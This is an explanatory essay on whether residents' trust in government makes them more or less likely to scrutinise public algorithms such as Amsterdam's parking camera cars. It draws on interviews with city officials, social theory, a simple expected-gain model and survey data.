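# How trust in government affects whether residents scrutinise public algorithms

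## The Amsterdam interviews and the claims they raised

A public algorithmic system is software that makes decisions about residents, or helps officials make them, together with the staff and rules around it. Public bodies use such systems to issue parking fines, value homes for tax, look for fraud and decide which problems to deal with first. Residents can scrutinise a system by looking up how it works, asking the authority about it, objecting to a decision, going to court or campaigning against the system. Civil servants in Amsterdam have suggested that residents' trust in the authority, age and wariness of technology affect whether they do any of this, and these claims are specific enough to test.

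The definition includes staff and rules because software rarely settles a case alone. Alfrink's doctoral dissertation at Delft University of Technology, *Contestable Artificial Intelligence* (2024), uses "algorithmic system" for any combination of people and machines that relies on computation for part of its decision-making. For example, Amsterdam's parking camera cars drive past more than 190,000 parking spaces, read number plates and check them against a national register of parking rights, according to the Algorithm Register's *Tax enforcement* entry, which the city last changed in July 2026. If nobody has paid, an inspector checks photographs of the scene for a valid reason, such as unloading, before the city sends a fine. The driver then has six weeks to object.

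### What the researchers did

In *Contestable Camera Cars*, Alfrink, Keller and colleagues (2023) investigated what stands in the way of making such systems "contestable", meaning open to dispute and able to change in response to it. They first made a film, just under two minutes long, about a camera car that looks for rubbish in the street rather than checking parking. The city sends its trucks wherever the resulting map shows the most rubbish. People feel watched and use the street less, and the software mistakes other objects for rubbish. The model's predictions become less accurate because they rest on old data, and rubbish piles up. The residents read an explanation, contact the city, talk to a representative and agree with the city on what to do. The city then prints the car's purpose on its side, discards personal data before transmission, has a person check the images and updates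 the model with new data.

The researchers showed this film to 17 Amsterdam civil servants who work with AI, in online interviews between May and September 2022. Most interviews took 30 to 45 minutes. They handpicked five people, asked them for further names, and gave priority to people who might see things differently. They stopped when new interviews added little. Ten of the 17 worked in urban innovation and research, and only two came from the department for traffic, public space and parking.

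The researchers analysed the transcripts using reflexive thematic analysis. In this method, a researcher reads the transcripts, tags passages of interest, sorts the tags into themes, and then revises and names the themes, examining their own viewpoint throughout. This produces an organised account of what people said, but it does not measure how common a view is and cannot show whether the view is correct. The analysis produced three themes covering 13 challenges. One challenge, "citizen capacities", draws on nine of the 17 interviews, and a single paragraph under that heading contains the five claims below.

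### Five claims about residents

1. Residents' willingness to engage depends on their view of city government. People who feel that the city does not solve their problems will be reluctant to take part.
2. How inclined residents are to scrutinise an algorithmic system depends, too, on how suspicious they are of technology in general.
3. That suspicion is partly generational. Younger people, for example, are more careful about sharing their data.
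4. Suspicion varies with what is at stake in a given situation.
5. A lack of trust can lead residents to reject the explanations and justifications they get from the city.

These claims are less precise than they look. Claim 1 concerns engagement in general, which could mean attending a neighbourhood meeting or disputing a fine. Its example is also more about responsiveness, the authority's readiness to answer residents and correct its errors, than about honesty. A resident can think officials are honest and still expect nothing to happen. Claim 2 leaves open whether suspicious residents check more or keep away. Claim 3 moves from scrutiny to data sharing, but withholding data from a system is a different act from checking it. Claim 4 leaves open whether higher stakes make people more or less suspicious, though more seems the natural guess.

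All five claims are officials' impressions of residents. Alfrink and colleagues interviewed no residents, which they name as a limitation of their study. They also did not set out to test whether trust or age affects scrutiny; officials made these remarks while discussing obstacles to contestability. The researchers attribute claim 1 to "many respondents" and do not say how many people held the other four. They asked respondents whether the analysis reflected their views, a step called member checking. This makes it more likely that the paper reports the officials' views faithfully, but it is not evidence that the officials are right about residents.

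Officials' impressions have some basis, since development teams answer emails from residents and staff test early versions of software with residents' representatives. But these contacts are with people who come forward. Respondents complained repeatedly that participation efforts fail to reach a representative group, and one spoke of "the usual suspects". So officials probably know least about the residents who stay away, who are the people claim 1 describes.

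Officials also have a stake in how people receive their systems. One respondent had worked on a proposal to use AI on welfare applications, which an advisory council opposed. The respondent felt that the council had not fully grasped the design, despite much effort to explain it. That may be true, but the council may also have understood the design and disliked it, and an official who worked on the proposal is poorly placed to tell which.

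In the interviews, a lack of trust appears among the obstacles to scrutiny. Alfrink, the lead researcher, is more sympathetic to distrust. His propositions for debate, which accompany the dissertation, include the statements that governments "cannot be trusted" around AI and that embracing distrust of AI is productive. The main question for the later evidence is whether a lack of trust hinders scrutiny or prompts it.

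The same interviews contain explanations for residents' silence that have little to do with trust. People may not know that an algorithm was involved in a decision, or which department to approach. Some residents and civic groups wrongly believed that the parking cars recorded the likenesses of people in the street. Technical measures confuse even the staff. One respondent said colleagues read an "intersection over union" score of 0.8 as 80 per cent accuracy, when it measures how far the area a model marks overlaps with the real object. Formal procedures still rely heavily on paper mail and can make people feel like offenders. Residents of affluent neighbourhoods report stray rubbish more than those in disadvantaged ones do. If residents with little trust in the city also have less time, money or education, researchers would have to account for those differences before attributing a lower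 rate of objections to low trust.

Amsterdam may also be unusual. Alfrink and colleagues note that its residents have a national reputation for being outspoken and sceptical of government, yet a city survey found that few of them believe they have any real influence. Officials' observations there may not apply in places where residents complain less or expect to have more influence.

### Trust, mistrust and distrust

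Claim 5 refers to a "lack of trust", which can describe quite different people. Trust in government is the expectation that a public body is competent, honest and well disposed towards residents. Residents can lack that expectation in at least two ways. They may mistrust the body, which means they stay watchful, withhold judgement and check what it does, or they may distrust it, which means they have a settled belief that it is incompetent, dishonest or hostile.

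The distinction between trust, mistrust and distrust comes from political science. In *How Trust, Mistrust and Distrust Shape the Governance of the COVID-19 Crisis*, Jennings, Stoker and colleagues built survey measures of the three attitudes and used them in Australia, Italy, the United Kingdom and the United States in May and June 2020. They studied the pandemic, but their definitions also apply here. They stress that a person who does not trust the government need not distrust it, and that one person can hold a mixture of these attitudes towards different institutions. They associate mistrust with making an effort to stay informed, and distrust with withdrawal or defiance, but these are expectations from their theoretical framework rather than findings.

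The difference matters for the Amsterdam claims because an official who says that residents do not trust the city could be describing people who read every document it publishes or people who have stopped opening its letters.

Suspicion of technology, the subject of claims 2 to 4, is wariness of digital systems and data collection regardless of who runs them, so a resident can think well of the council and still dislike its cameras.

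### Explanation and justification

Claim 5 also combines explanations with justifications. An explanation describes how a system works or reached a decision, while a justification gives reasons why the decision, or the use of the system, is right by an outside standard such as law. Alfrink and colleagues take this distinction from Clément Henin and Daniel Le Métayer, who argue that people need justifications as well as explanations to contest a decision, because contesting it means showing that it is inappropriate.

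*Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making* (Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the gap between explaining a decision and justifying it with a bank's model that scores loan applicants from 0 to 1, where a higher score means a higher risk of default. One applicant starts from a base of 0.4. A low income adds 0.2, two recent defaults add 0.3 and a stable job takes off 0.1. The total of 0.8 is over the bank's limit, so the bank refuses the loan. The explanation is complete in the sense that the applicant can see what each fact contributed, but it doesn't include a reason why a lender ought to count a low income against anyone.

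Tajouri and colleagues put more emphasis on the person receiving the decision, defining justification as giving reasons meant to make the decision acceptable to that person. They also note that neither the EU's data protection regulation nor its AI Act explicitly requires a justification, although both require forms of transparency. Amsterdam seems to have similar priorities. Alfrink and colleagues found that the city made explanations available but showed less interest in, or awareness of, the need for justifications.

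The city's public description of the camera cars sets out the steps from photograph to fine. In it, the city also argues that catching more people who have not paid is fair to those who have, but the field headed "Considerations" is empty.

A resident can reject the city's explanation or its justification. A driver who does not believe that the camera read the plate correctly rejects the explanation. Another driver may accept every detail of the record but reject the justification, because they think it is wrong for the city to patrol streets with cameras. That driver may not doubt anyone's honesty or competence, so a study must record which answer people rejected, and why, to determine whether trust played a part.

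### From looking something up to going to court

Scrutiny is anything a resident does to check a system or its decisions. The easiest kind is looking something up, for instance in an algorithm register, a public list where an authority describes the algorithms it uses. Residents may not learn much there. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) examined one municipal algorithm and found that its register entry "raised more questions than it answered" for ombudsmen and civil society organisations, who have more practice at scrutiny than most residents. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), a study of the Canadian government's AI register, describes a further risk. If scrutiny ends at the register instead of starting there, the register may steady public trust on the surface while people still have no way to challenge a decision.

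Schmude et al. (2025) distinguish explainability, which helps people understand a system and make informed decisions, from contestability, which lets them challenge and appeal what the system decides. In Amsterdam, a resident can start by calling the city's central telephone number with a question. After that, the procedures are formal. Civil servants assess complaints, while an internal committee handles objections, which are formal requests that the authority reconsider its own decision. The officials whom Alfrink and colleagues interviewed placed the ombudsperson next and a judge last.

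The legal route can be shorter. According to *If you disagree with a decision by a government organisation*, a public guide from the Dutch judiciary (Rechtspraak), a person whose objection fails can go straight to the administrative court and usually has six weeks to do so. They don't need a lawyer, but they usually have to pay a fee.

All of these steps concern one decision about one person. Residents can also dispute how developers build a system, or the policy it carries out. Alfrink and colleagues draw these as separate loops in a diagram of how a city might respond to disputes. Two more loops carry the pattern of appeals back to developers and policy-makers. Without them, a thousand drivers could win their cases and the software would keep making the same mistake. Campaigners and council members who press for a change of policy are therefore scrutinising the system too, even if they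 have never been fined.

Acceptance is approval of a system or willingness to live with its decisions. Surveys ask about it far more often than they ask about scrutiny, but people who accept a system may still scrutinise it. Suppose that two Amsterdam drivers, Anna and Bram, each receive a parking fine. Anna thinks the camera cars are a good idea because they catch people who do not pay. She still opens the photographs, sees that they show her unloading a washing machine, and objects. Bram thinks the cars amount to surveillance, but he pays without looking at the photographs because he expects that arguing with the city would waste an evening. A survey on acceptance would count Anna as a supporter and Bram as an opponent, even though only Anna checked the system's decision.

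## Why trust could either reduce or increase scrutiny

Bram paid his parking fine without opening the photographs because he expected the city to ignore him. A driver with great faith in the city might also pay without looking, assuming the camera and the inspector were right. Social theorists give reasons why trust could make people check less or more. Most of them were writing about employees, customers or voters, and they did not measure how often residents check official decisions. Their work therefore offers predictions about scrutiny that still need to be tested.

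### Trust as a substitute for checking

The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann's *Trust and Power* (2017), an English edition of work first published in German in 1968 and 1975, treats trust as a way of reducing complexity. Luhmann wrote that a person with no trust at all could not even get up in the morning. The future holds more possibilities than anyone can consider, and a person who took them all seriously could not decide anything. People who trust "prune the future" by acting as if some possible events will not happen.

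Instead of trusting the city, a driver could try to work out how likely a fine is to be wrong by finding out how often the cameras misread number plates, how carefully inspectors study the photographs and how many objections succeed. Lewis and Weigert (1985), in *Trust as a Social Reality*, call this approach rational prediction and point out that nobody has the time or resources to rely on it alone. Trust is much quicker because the person stops considering certain bad outcomes. It requires some familiarity with the other party, but it goes beyond what the evidence supports. Lewis and Weigert say that people have reached the cognitive side of trust when they no longer need or want further evidence. If that is right, people who trust the city will look things up less, almost by definition.

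Luhmann's argument gives a good reason why trusting people might stop checking, but a weaker reason to think that people without trust will start, because distrust simplifies life too. Lewis and Weigert note that a distrustful person also has a ready course of action, which is to be suspicious, monitor the other party and use whatever safeguards institutions provide. That description fits the prediction that low trust leads to scrutiny. But a resident can simplify even further by deciding that the city is always wrong and never listens, and then has no reason to open its letters.

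*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, in the expectation that this party will do something that matters to the person trusting, "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control that other party". In the paper's model, a supervisor lets an employee handle an important account only if the supervisor's trust in the employee is greater than the risk in the situation. The paper also discusses psychologist Lloyd Strickland's earlier suggestion that supervisors with little trust will monitor more.

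Applied to residents, the model implies that a driver who trusts the city will let a small fine pass but may look at the evidence for a large one. This could explain the Amsterdam officials' remark that suspicion varies with what is at stake. Residents who seem more suspicious may trust the city as much as before but have more to lose.

The definition describes a willingness to rely on someone whether or not you can monitor them, which is different from refusing to monitor them. A driver may trust the city and still open the photographs because they are a click away. The difference in power between residents and government is a more serious problem. Supervisors monitor employees as part of their job and can act on what they find, but a resident has no such authority over a tax office. Witkam (2024), in *Open government and public trust*, a doctoral dissertation at Leiden University, observes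 that citizens have no choice but to accept vulnerability in their uneven relationship with government. An unchecked payment is therefore not always a sign of trust. Mayer and colleagues similarly note that people may cooperate with someone they do not trust if they lack alternatives, as Bram did in paying.

### Hardin's case for distrust

The American political theorist Russell Hardin doubted that most citizens could trust their government at all, and thought they should not feel obliged to try. He described trust as a three-part relation in which A trusts B to do X. Witkam adopts this view and gives the example of a person who trusts a municipality to assess their property fairly and correctly. Hardin added the demanding condition that A must have grounds for thinking B has a reason to take A's interests seriously. Residents seldom know enough about the officials and software behind a decision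 to have such grounds.

Hardin connected this with a liberal tradition that includes James Madison, one of the main designers of the US constitution. Thinkers in this tradition wanted separate powers and independent courts because they assumed officials might abuse their position. Hardin called this attitude "liberal distrust". Parviainen, Koski and colleagues note in *Building and Eroding the Citizen–State Relationship in the Era of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2025) that he also regarded doubt and distrust as the proper response to a government that performs badly.

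In reply to a later essay by Hardin, Möllering (2013) argued in *Trust without knowledge* that trust in government may be overrated, but that calling it impossible or unnecessary goes too far. Möllering added that Hardin's substitutes, confidence and distrust, are not simple alternatives to trust. The main difficulty in applying Hardin's argument to scrutiny, though, is that it concerns which attitude citizens are justified in holding, and a resident who is fully justified in distrusting the city can still do nothing about it.

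Liberal institutions might make residents less watchful. Someone who believes that auditors, an ombudsperson and the courts make officials follow the rules may see little need to check whether a fine is correct. But an administrative court hears a case only when somebody brings one. That person may distrust the city, but probably has some faith in the judge. Lewis and Weigert write that no safeguard is foolproof, and that suspicious people eventually have to rely on some kind of trust.

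### Trust as a reason to speak up

Trust could also increase scrutiny, because people may see no point in complaining if they think nobody will listen. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways people respond when a firm or other organisation gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or stay and try to change things, which he called voice. Voice usually takes more effort than exit and has a less certain result, so people are more likely to try it when they think they can make a difference. Loyalty, meaning attachment to the organisation, makes them slower to leave and gives them more reason to speak up.

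Hirschman developed the idea after studying the Nigerian railways, which performed poorly even though lorries were competing for their freight. He thought this competition reduced the pressure on the railways to improve, because the customers who would have complained most forcefully switched to lorries.

Residents can rarely switch to another public authority. Lahusen, Maggetti and Slavkovik (2024), in *Trust, trustworthiness and AI governance*, point out that public authorities are the sole providers of services in sensitive areas of people's lives and make binding decisions. A driver can stop parking in Amsterdam, but a homeowner who dislikes the city's valuations can escape them only by moving. When exit is this difficult, voicing objections is the main way left to get a bad decision changed, and its value depends on whether officials respond.

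In a later essay, *Familiarity, Confidence, Trust*, Luhmann (2000) comes to a similar conclusion by distinguishing trust from confidence. People are confident when they act without considering an alternative, as when they take a walk and assume that no car will leave the road and hit them. They trust when they choose to take a risk that they could have avoided and would regret if it went badly, such as hiring a babysitter. By this definition, living under a city's tax system takes confidence, since residents can't opt out. Filing an objection takes trust, because residents choose to spend an evening on it and will regret doing so if the city sends back a standard letter.

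Luhmann says that people who lack trust withdraw from activities that depend on it, for example by putting off medical treatment or not investing in industry. He also suggests that political trust shrinks to mere confidence when people come to believe that voting has no real influence. His early work gives the best-known reason to think that trust replaces checking, but these points give a reason to think that people without trust will not bother to object. The two arguments are compatible because they concern trust in different things. For example, a driver may trust the city both to issue correct fines and to listen when a fine is incorrect.

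The political philosopher Brian Barry identified a gap in Hirschman's scheme in a 1974 review. He argued that whether to leave and whether to speak up are separate choices. A resident who cannot leave can still keep quiet, and for a modest fine that is often the easiest option. Loyalty also differs from trust. A resident might be attached to Amsterdam but think its government hopeless, or might be so loyal that complaining feels disloyal. Even a resident who firmly believes that the city corrects its errors might do nothing, assuming that somebody else will report the problem.

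### Low trust with a sense of influence

The sociologist William Gamson combined the two lines of thought in *Power and Discontent* (1968). He expected people to mobilise most when they have little trust in the authorities but strongly believe they can influence them. On this view, people who trust the authorities see no need to act. Distrust could produce a protest movement where people feel they have influence, but resignation where they feel powerless and see no point in acting.

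Gamson also expected trust to affect the methods people use. Groups with confidence in the authorities tend to use persuasion, while alienated groups tend to use pressure. In Amsterdam, a trusting driver might phone the city to explain that she was unloading, while a distrustful one might go to a journalist. A researcher who counted only formal objections would miss both.

The phrase "sense of influence" in Gamson's hypothesis is ambiguous. It could mean what survey researchers call internal efficacy, a person's belief in their own ability to take part in politics, or external efficacy, the belief that the authorities will respond. If it means external efficacy, the hypothesis applies to people who distrust the authorities but still expect them to listen, and there may be few such people. If it means internal efficacy, the hypothesis covers more people, but they are less likely to act. For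 example, a retired lawyer may be sure that she could write an excellent objection, but also sure that the city would reject it. Gamson was also writing about groups that put pressure on governments, so the hypothesis may not apply to an individual contesting a fine.

In *In Praise of Skepticism* (2022), the political scientist Pippa Norris argues that people should trust a public body to the extent that it deserves it. They can go wrong by trusting a body that is incompetent or corrupt, or by distrusting one that does its job well. Norris recommends sceptical trust, which is based on evidence and withdrawn when the evidence changes. Lahusen and colleagues use a similar term, "watchful trust", when they discuss how public authorities use algorithms. A resident with this attitude might check a few decisions, find them correct and check less often afterwards.

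A person can rely on the city in general and still look closely at an unusual bill. By Lewis and Weigert's standard, somebody who wants to verify a decision does not yet trust the people who made it, but this disagreement is partly about what "trust" means. Verification also takes skill. Parviainen and colleagues note that many citizens lack the knowledge to judge whether an algorithm-based decision is fair, and that learning to read code would not tell them whether the decision was legal. These residents have to rely on auditors, journalists or campaigners, and must decide which of them to trust. Norris's argument is mainly about how people should give their trust, and many people may not do it that way.

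### An illustration with numbers

A small model shows how both predictions could be right. It is an illustration and not a finding, and its numbers are hypothetical. Suppose that a resident receives a decision and has to choose whether to check it and, if it is wrong, get it put right. Let p be the chance, in the resident's opinion, that the decision is wrong. Let q be the chance that the city would correct it if it were wrong. B is what the resident would gain from a correction, and C is the cost of the whole effort, including time. The resident checks when

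p × q × B > C.

The left side is the resident's expected gain from checking. If p or q is zero, that gain is zero, and the resident does nothing however large B is.

Suppose that a single level of trust, t, determines both beliefs, from 0 for no trust to 1 for complete trust. A resident with more trust thinks errors are less likely, so p = 1 − t, and corrections are more likely, so q = t. The resident then checks when t × (1 − t) is greater than C ÷ B.

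If B is €400 and C is €20, people check only if t × (1 − t) exceeds 0.05. This is true for t between about 0.05 and 0.95, so everyone checks except people with almost no trust or almost complete trust. If the cost rises to €80, the product has to exceed 0.2, and only people with trust between about 0.28 and 0.72 check. The expected gain is greatest at t = 0.5, where it is €100, so nobody checks if the cost is higher than that.

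In this model, more trust increases checking among people who have little trust and reduces it among people who have a lot. If checking costs €80, a resident with a trust level of 0.1 does not check, because the expected gain is only €36. At 0.3 the expected gain is €84, just enough for the resident to check. At 0.9 it is €36 again, so the resident does not check. Two surveys could therefore report opposite results if one covered a city with low trust and the other a city with high trust. A researcher who fitted a straight line to data from both cities might find no relationship.

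Trust also matters less when checking is cheap. If residents were spread evenly over the trust scale from 0 to 1, about 89 per cent would check at a cost of €20, but only about 45 per cent at €80. Larger stakes have the same effect as lower costs, because the decision depends only on the ratio of C to B. A resident who could gain €1,600 at a cost of €80 would behave like one who could gain €400 at a cost of €20.

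### Trust in correctness and trust in responsiveness

A single number for trust combines two beliefs that the theories treat separately. A resident can trust the city to get decisions right, which lowers p, and can trust it to listen and correct mistakes, which raises q. Someone who holds one of these beliefs need not hold the other.

Mayer and colleagues provide some support for separating trust in correctness from trust in responsiveness. They divide trustworthiness into ability, benevolence and integrity, and argue that each can vary independently. In their example, a mentor at work may be honest but know too little to help, or may be honest and capable but have no particular attachment to the employee. Trust in correctness seems to depend mostly on ability, while trust in responsiveness seems to depend more on benevolence and integrity, since officials have to care enough to look again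 and be honest enough to admit a mistake.

Research on open government suggests that people judge a government's competence, benevolence and honesty separately. Witkam describes Dutch experiments in which Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen gave people information about local air pollution policy, and the effects on these three perceptions differed. Grimmelikhuijsen suggested that a fully transparent government may come across as honest but not very competent, because people can see its mistakes. The experiments did not measure scrutiny, but a resident who saw the city as honest and prone to mistakes would have a good reason to check its decisions.

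The table below keeps B at €400 and lets p and q be either 0.2 or 0.8.

| What the resident believes | p | q | Expected gain | Checks at €20? | Checks at €80? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An error is likely and the city would correct it | 0.8 | 0.8 | €256 | Yes | Yes |
| An error is likely but the city would not correct it | 0.8 | 0.2 | €64 | Yes | No |
| An error is unlikely but the city would correct it | 0.2 | 0.8 | €64 | Yes | No |
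| An error is unlikely and the city would not correct it | 0.2 | 0.2 | €16 | No | No |

Residents have the most reason to check a decision when they doubt it but trust the city to correct errors. This is close to Gamson's combination of low trust and high influence, which can coexist because a resident may distrust the decision yet still expect to influence what happens afterwards. A resident could come to this view by winning an objection, which shows that the city makes mistakes and fixes them.

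If objecting costs €80, both residents with an expected gain of €64 stay silent. One expects the city not to listen, and the other thinks the decision is probably right. Researchers could not tell the two apart from records of objections, or from a survey with a single question about trust in the city. They would have to ask separately how often people think the city makes mistakes and how often people think it corrects them.

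Responsiveness also makes more difference to people who doubt the decision. Raising q from 0.2 to 0.8 adds €192 to the expected gain of someone who thinks an error likely, but only €48 for someone who thinks it unlikely. Amsterdam officials claim that people hold back when the city does not solve their problems, which would be an effect of low q. If they are right, an accuracy report would do little to encourage those residents, and might discourage them further by lowering p.

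### Motives and circumstances outside the model

People also object for reasons other than money. Someone who feels that the city has treated them like a cheat may be angry enough to spend €80 worth of time disputing a €10 error. Others check because they think citizens ought to, or because they want to spare their neighbours the same mistake. B includes only what the resident personally stands to gain, so the model cannot explain why someone who has never been fined would campaign against the cameras.

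A resident who does not know that software valued their home, or that they can object, has no reason to estimate p or q. Help from others can change every part of the calculation. A neighbour who won a case may raise a resident's estimates of both p and q, and an advice centre that writes the letter reduces C.

The model also treats checking as one decision, but people often check in steps. Anna's look at the photographs took her only a few minutes, and by the time she had to decide whether to object, she was nearly certain that the fine was wrong. Trust might have little effect on whether somebody takes a quick look but a much larger effect on whether they go to court.

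Finally, a lack of power can produce trust, although the model treats trust as the starting point. Parviainen and colleagues draw on earlier research to suggest that people who face procedures they cannot understand may feel insecure and compensate with excessive, groundless trust in the authorities. These people would report high trust and rarely object, but trust would not be why they stayed silent. To object, they would need a procedure they could understand and use.

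## Surveys of trust, participation and attitudes to government algorithms

Political scientists who study the effects of trust have most often looked at people's views on policy, and less often at voting, protest and obedience to rules. Surveys about government algorithms mostly measure public awareness and approval. Neither kind of research measures scrutiny directly, so any conclusions about scrutiny have to be inferred.

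### Trust and taking part in politics

In a 2024 meta-analysis, a political scientist combined 329 estimates from 61 papers on the consequences of political trust, based on about 3.6 million observations. The meta-analysis converted the estimates to correlations, which run from −1 to 1, and averaged them. A positive correlation between trust and voting means that people with more trust vote more, a negative one means that they vote less, and zero means that there is no straight-line relationship.

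Most of the correlations are small. Suppose half of a city's residents trust the government and half of all residents vote. A correlation of 0.06 would then mean that 53 per cent of the trusting half vote, compared with 47 per cent of the other half. With a correlation of 0.01, the figures would be 50.5 and 49.5 per cent.

| Outcome | Average correlation with trust | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
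| Following COVID-19 rules, and related attitudes | 0.13 | 0.03 to 0.23 |
| Support for environmental policy | 0.09 | 0.03 to 0.15 |
| Voting in elections | 0.06 | 0.01 to 0.11 |
| Voting for parties that reject the mainstream | −0.05 | −0.06 to −0.03 |
| Informal participation, such as protests and boycotts | 0.01 | Includes zero |

The meta-analysis shows almost no relationship between trust and protest, and people with little trust are slightly less likely to vote. It concludes that such people tend to leave political life (Hirschman's "exit") instead of using their "voice". Some scholars had hoped that falling trust was a sign of "critical citizens", who expect more of government and put pressure on it between elections, but if they were right, people with little trust should protest more.

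That conclusion goes a little further than the numbers support. A correlation near zero means people with little trust protest about as much as everyone else, so they have not withdrawn from protest. An average can also hide opposite patterns. Earlier research found that low trust went with more informal participation in some countries and less in others. The same could happen within one country if watchful people protest and hostile people stay at home. Almost all the papers used blunt questions about trust that cannot separate mistrust from distrust. The average also does not test Gamson's hypothesis, which expects action from people who have little trust but feel they have influence.

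Still, the results count against the view that losing trust generally makes people more active. The correlation with following COVID-19 rules is the largest in the table, and it fits the idea that trusting people do what the authorities ask. But people can comply with a decision and also check it, as when a driver checks that a fine is correct before paying it.

### How voting and protest differ from checking a decision

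A council learns very little from a vote about what residents think of an algorithm. Alfrink and colleagues drew a diagram from their Amsterdam interviews in which residents elect politicians, politicians make policy, and developers turn some of that policy into software. A voter who dislikes the camera cars has to weigh them against housing, schools and other election issues. A driver who objects to a fine is disputing one decision and may have no interest in politics.

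Protest is also public and usually needs a crowd, while an objection is private and starts with a letter and a deadline. A single case can still involve close scrutiny of a system. One Amsterdam official pointed out that a judge who rules on a decision influenced by a model's prediction also implicitly rules on the model. Another described showing a court exactly which images a parking camera car had captured.

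Some surveys ask about activities closer to scrutiny than voting. In 2025, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, surveyed people in 33 of its member countries about trust. According to the OECD's *Political voice, barriers to participation and implications for trust in government* (2026), 79 per cent said they had voted in the last national election. When asked about the previous year, 23 per cent said they had signed a petition, 10 per cent had contacted a politician or government official, 9 per cent had demonstrated and 8 per cent had taken part in a public consultation.

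The survey also shows why people might expect little from speaking up. When asked what stops people like them from having a say, 40 per cent chose the answer that elected officials do not care what they want, compared with 21 per cent who cited a lack of time and 19 per cent who cited a lack of money. Only 32 per cent thought a government would be likely to adopt opinions from a public consultation. This is consistent with the Amsterdam officials' claim that people hold back when they expect no response, but it is evidence about influence over policy, and someone who thinks politicians never listen may still expect a clerk to cancel a mistaken fine.

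Ireland fits the officials' claim poorly. Slightly more than half of Irish respondents said that elected officials do not care about people like them, yet 49 per cent of people there had contacted a politician in the past year, far above the average. More than half were also confident in their own ability to take part in politics. This pattern fits the version of Gamson's hypothesis in which a sense of influence means confidence in one's own abilities. But Ireland is only one country, and its politicians may be easier to reach.

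Trust in the national government may also be the wrong measure for local systems. The OECD's *Trust steadies but people still do not feel heard* (2026) found that 40 per cent of people reported high or moderately high trust in their national government, while 43 per cent reported low or no trust. Trust in local government, the civil service and the courts tended to be significantly higher. A resident with a parking fine deals with those bodies, so asking about the national government could make them seem more pessimistic about objecting than they are.

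### Knowing that an algorithm exists

Residents cannot scrutinise an algorithm they have never heard of. In *The Public Algorithms Survey in Allegheny County*, Lin, Schwanke and colleagues (2023) asked people in and around Pittsburgh, Pennsylvania, what they knew about local algorithms. The city and county used several, including tools for screening reports of child abuse and neglect, assessing defendants before trial and predicting crime.

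In April 2021, the researchers emailed 7,982 people on a university's research registry, and 1,566 of them, about one in five, completed the survey. The researchers weighted the answers to match the county's population by age, gender, ethnicity, education and income. Even after weighting, people who sign up for research and answer questions about algorithms are probably more curious than average, so awareness in the county may have been lower than the survey suggests.

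Only 8 per cent of respondents said they knew of an algorithm that the city or county used to make decisions or help make them, and another 25 per cent were unsure. But when the researchers listed local tools by name, 52 per cent said they had heard of the "smart" traffic lights and 29 per cent of the predictive policing tool, while 34 per cent had heard of nothing on the list.

Some people probably knew about the traffic lights but did not think of them as an algorithm that makes decisions. Others may have ticked a name because it sounded familiar. The lower figure seems more relevant to scrutiny, since residents are not given a list of tools when they receive a decision. But 56 per cent said that public algorithms had at least some effect on their own lives, so many people apparently believed that algorithms affected them but could not name one to ask about.

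Low awareness makes any effect of trust hard to see. Suppose that only 8 per cent of residents knew about a system, and that lower trust doubled the chance that one of them would look into it, from 10 to 20 per cent. The share of all residents looking into it would rise from 0.8 to 1.6 per cent, or from about 13 people to 25 in a sample of 1,566.

Awareness of an algorithm matters less for objections to individual decisions. A homeowner can dispute a tax valuation because the house next door sold for less, without knowing that software produced the figure. The authority might then correct that valuation without changing the software. The homeowner would have to know about the software to question it.

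People often learn about public algorithms through contact with the authorities. Lin and colleagues found that people who had dealt with a local government service were 2.8 times as likely to know of an algorithm as people who had not. Among those who had heard of one, 48 per cent mentioned the news as a source, and 24 per cent mentioned direct experience, such as a decision about themselves or a friend.

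Contact with services could produce a misleading link between trust and scrutiny. Non-white respondents were more aware of public algorithms than white respondents, and two to three times as likely to disagree strongly with their use. If they also had more contact with social services and the police, and trusted the county less as a result, a researcher might find that people with low trust know more about algorithms and conclude that distrust makes people look things up. But these respondents would have learned about the algorithms by being subject to them. Lin and colleagues did not report how awareness varied with trust, so their survey cannot show whether distrust leads people to find out about algorithms.

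Their respondents approved of some uses much more than others. In transport, 71 per cent agreed that governments should use algorithms, and in public health 55 per cent did. Only 37 per cent agreed for criminal justice, and the same share for social services. This fits the Amsterdam officials' remark that suspicion depends on what is at stake, because a mistake at a traffic light usually does less harm than one in a courtroom. But the policy areas also differ in other ways, including how people regard the police and welfare agencies.

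The most common worry was secrecy, with 73 per cent of respondents concerned that the public learns little about how algorithms work. Sixty-five per cent were concerned that the public has too little involvement in creating and maintaining them. These answers suggest a wide demand for information, but ticking a box in favour of openness takes little effort, and the survey did not test whether respondents would open a document if offered one.

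### Trust and approval of government AI

The OECD's 2025 survey included a new question about government use of AI, and *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (OECD, 2026) reports the results. Respondents rated, from 0 to 10, their confidence that government agencies using AI would achieve six outcomes. A score of 6 or more counted as confident. On average, 43 per cent were confident that AI would bring services better suited to individual needs and 42 per cent that it would cut costs. Fewer were confident of fair treatment (35 per cent), openness about where government uses AI (34 per cent) or protection of personal information (32 per cent).

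The largest group, 35 per cent of respondents, was not confident about any of the six outcomes. The OECD calls these people "very skeptical", but the label also covers people without a view, since anyone who chose the midpoint or "don't know" for every outcome would be in this group. About a quarter of the answers on each outcome were one of those two.

People who trusted their government tended to be more optimistic about its use of AI, but this pattern did not hold between countries. Norwegians usually report high trust in government, yet more than 40 per cent of them had low confidence in government AI. Both findings can be true because Norwegians who trust their government can be more optimistic than those who don't, even if Norwegians as a whole are more cautious than, say, Koreans. So nobody can predict a country's attitude to government AI from its level of trust alone.

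The OECD also used a regression to estimate how strongly each factor was associated with the number of the six outcomes a person was confident about, holding the other factors constant. People who thought the government would regulate new technologies appropriately were confident about 0.75 more outcomes, on average, than otherwise similar people who did not. People who said they could explain AI to others were confident about 0.74 more than those who did not know what it was. Trust in the national government and the civil service had smaller associations with the number of outcomes.

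Trust may still matter despite this result. Believing that a government will regulate AI well is very similar to believing that it will use AI well, and both probably depend on trusting it. When a regression includes both beliefs, the estimate for the belief about regulation can include much of the influence of trust.

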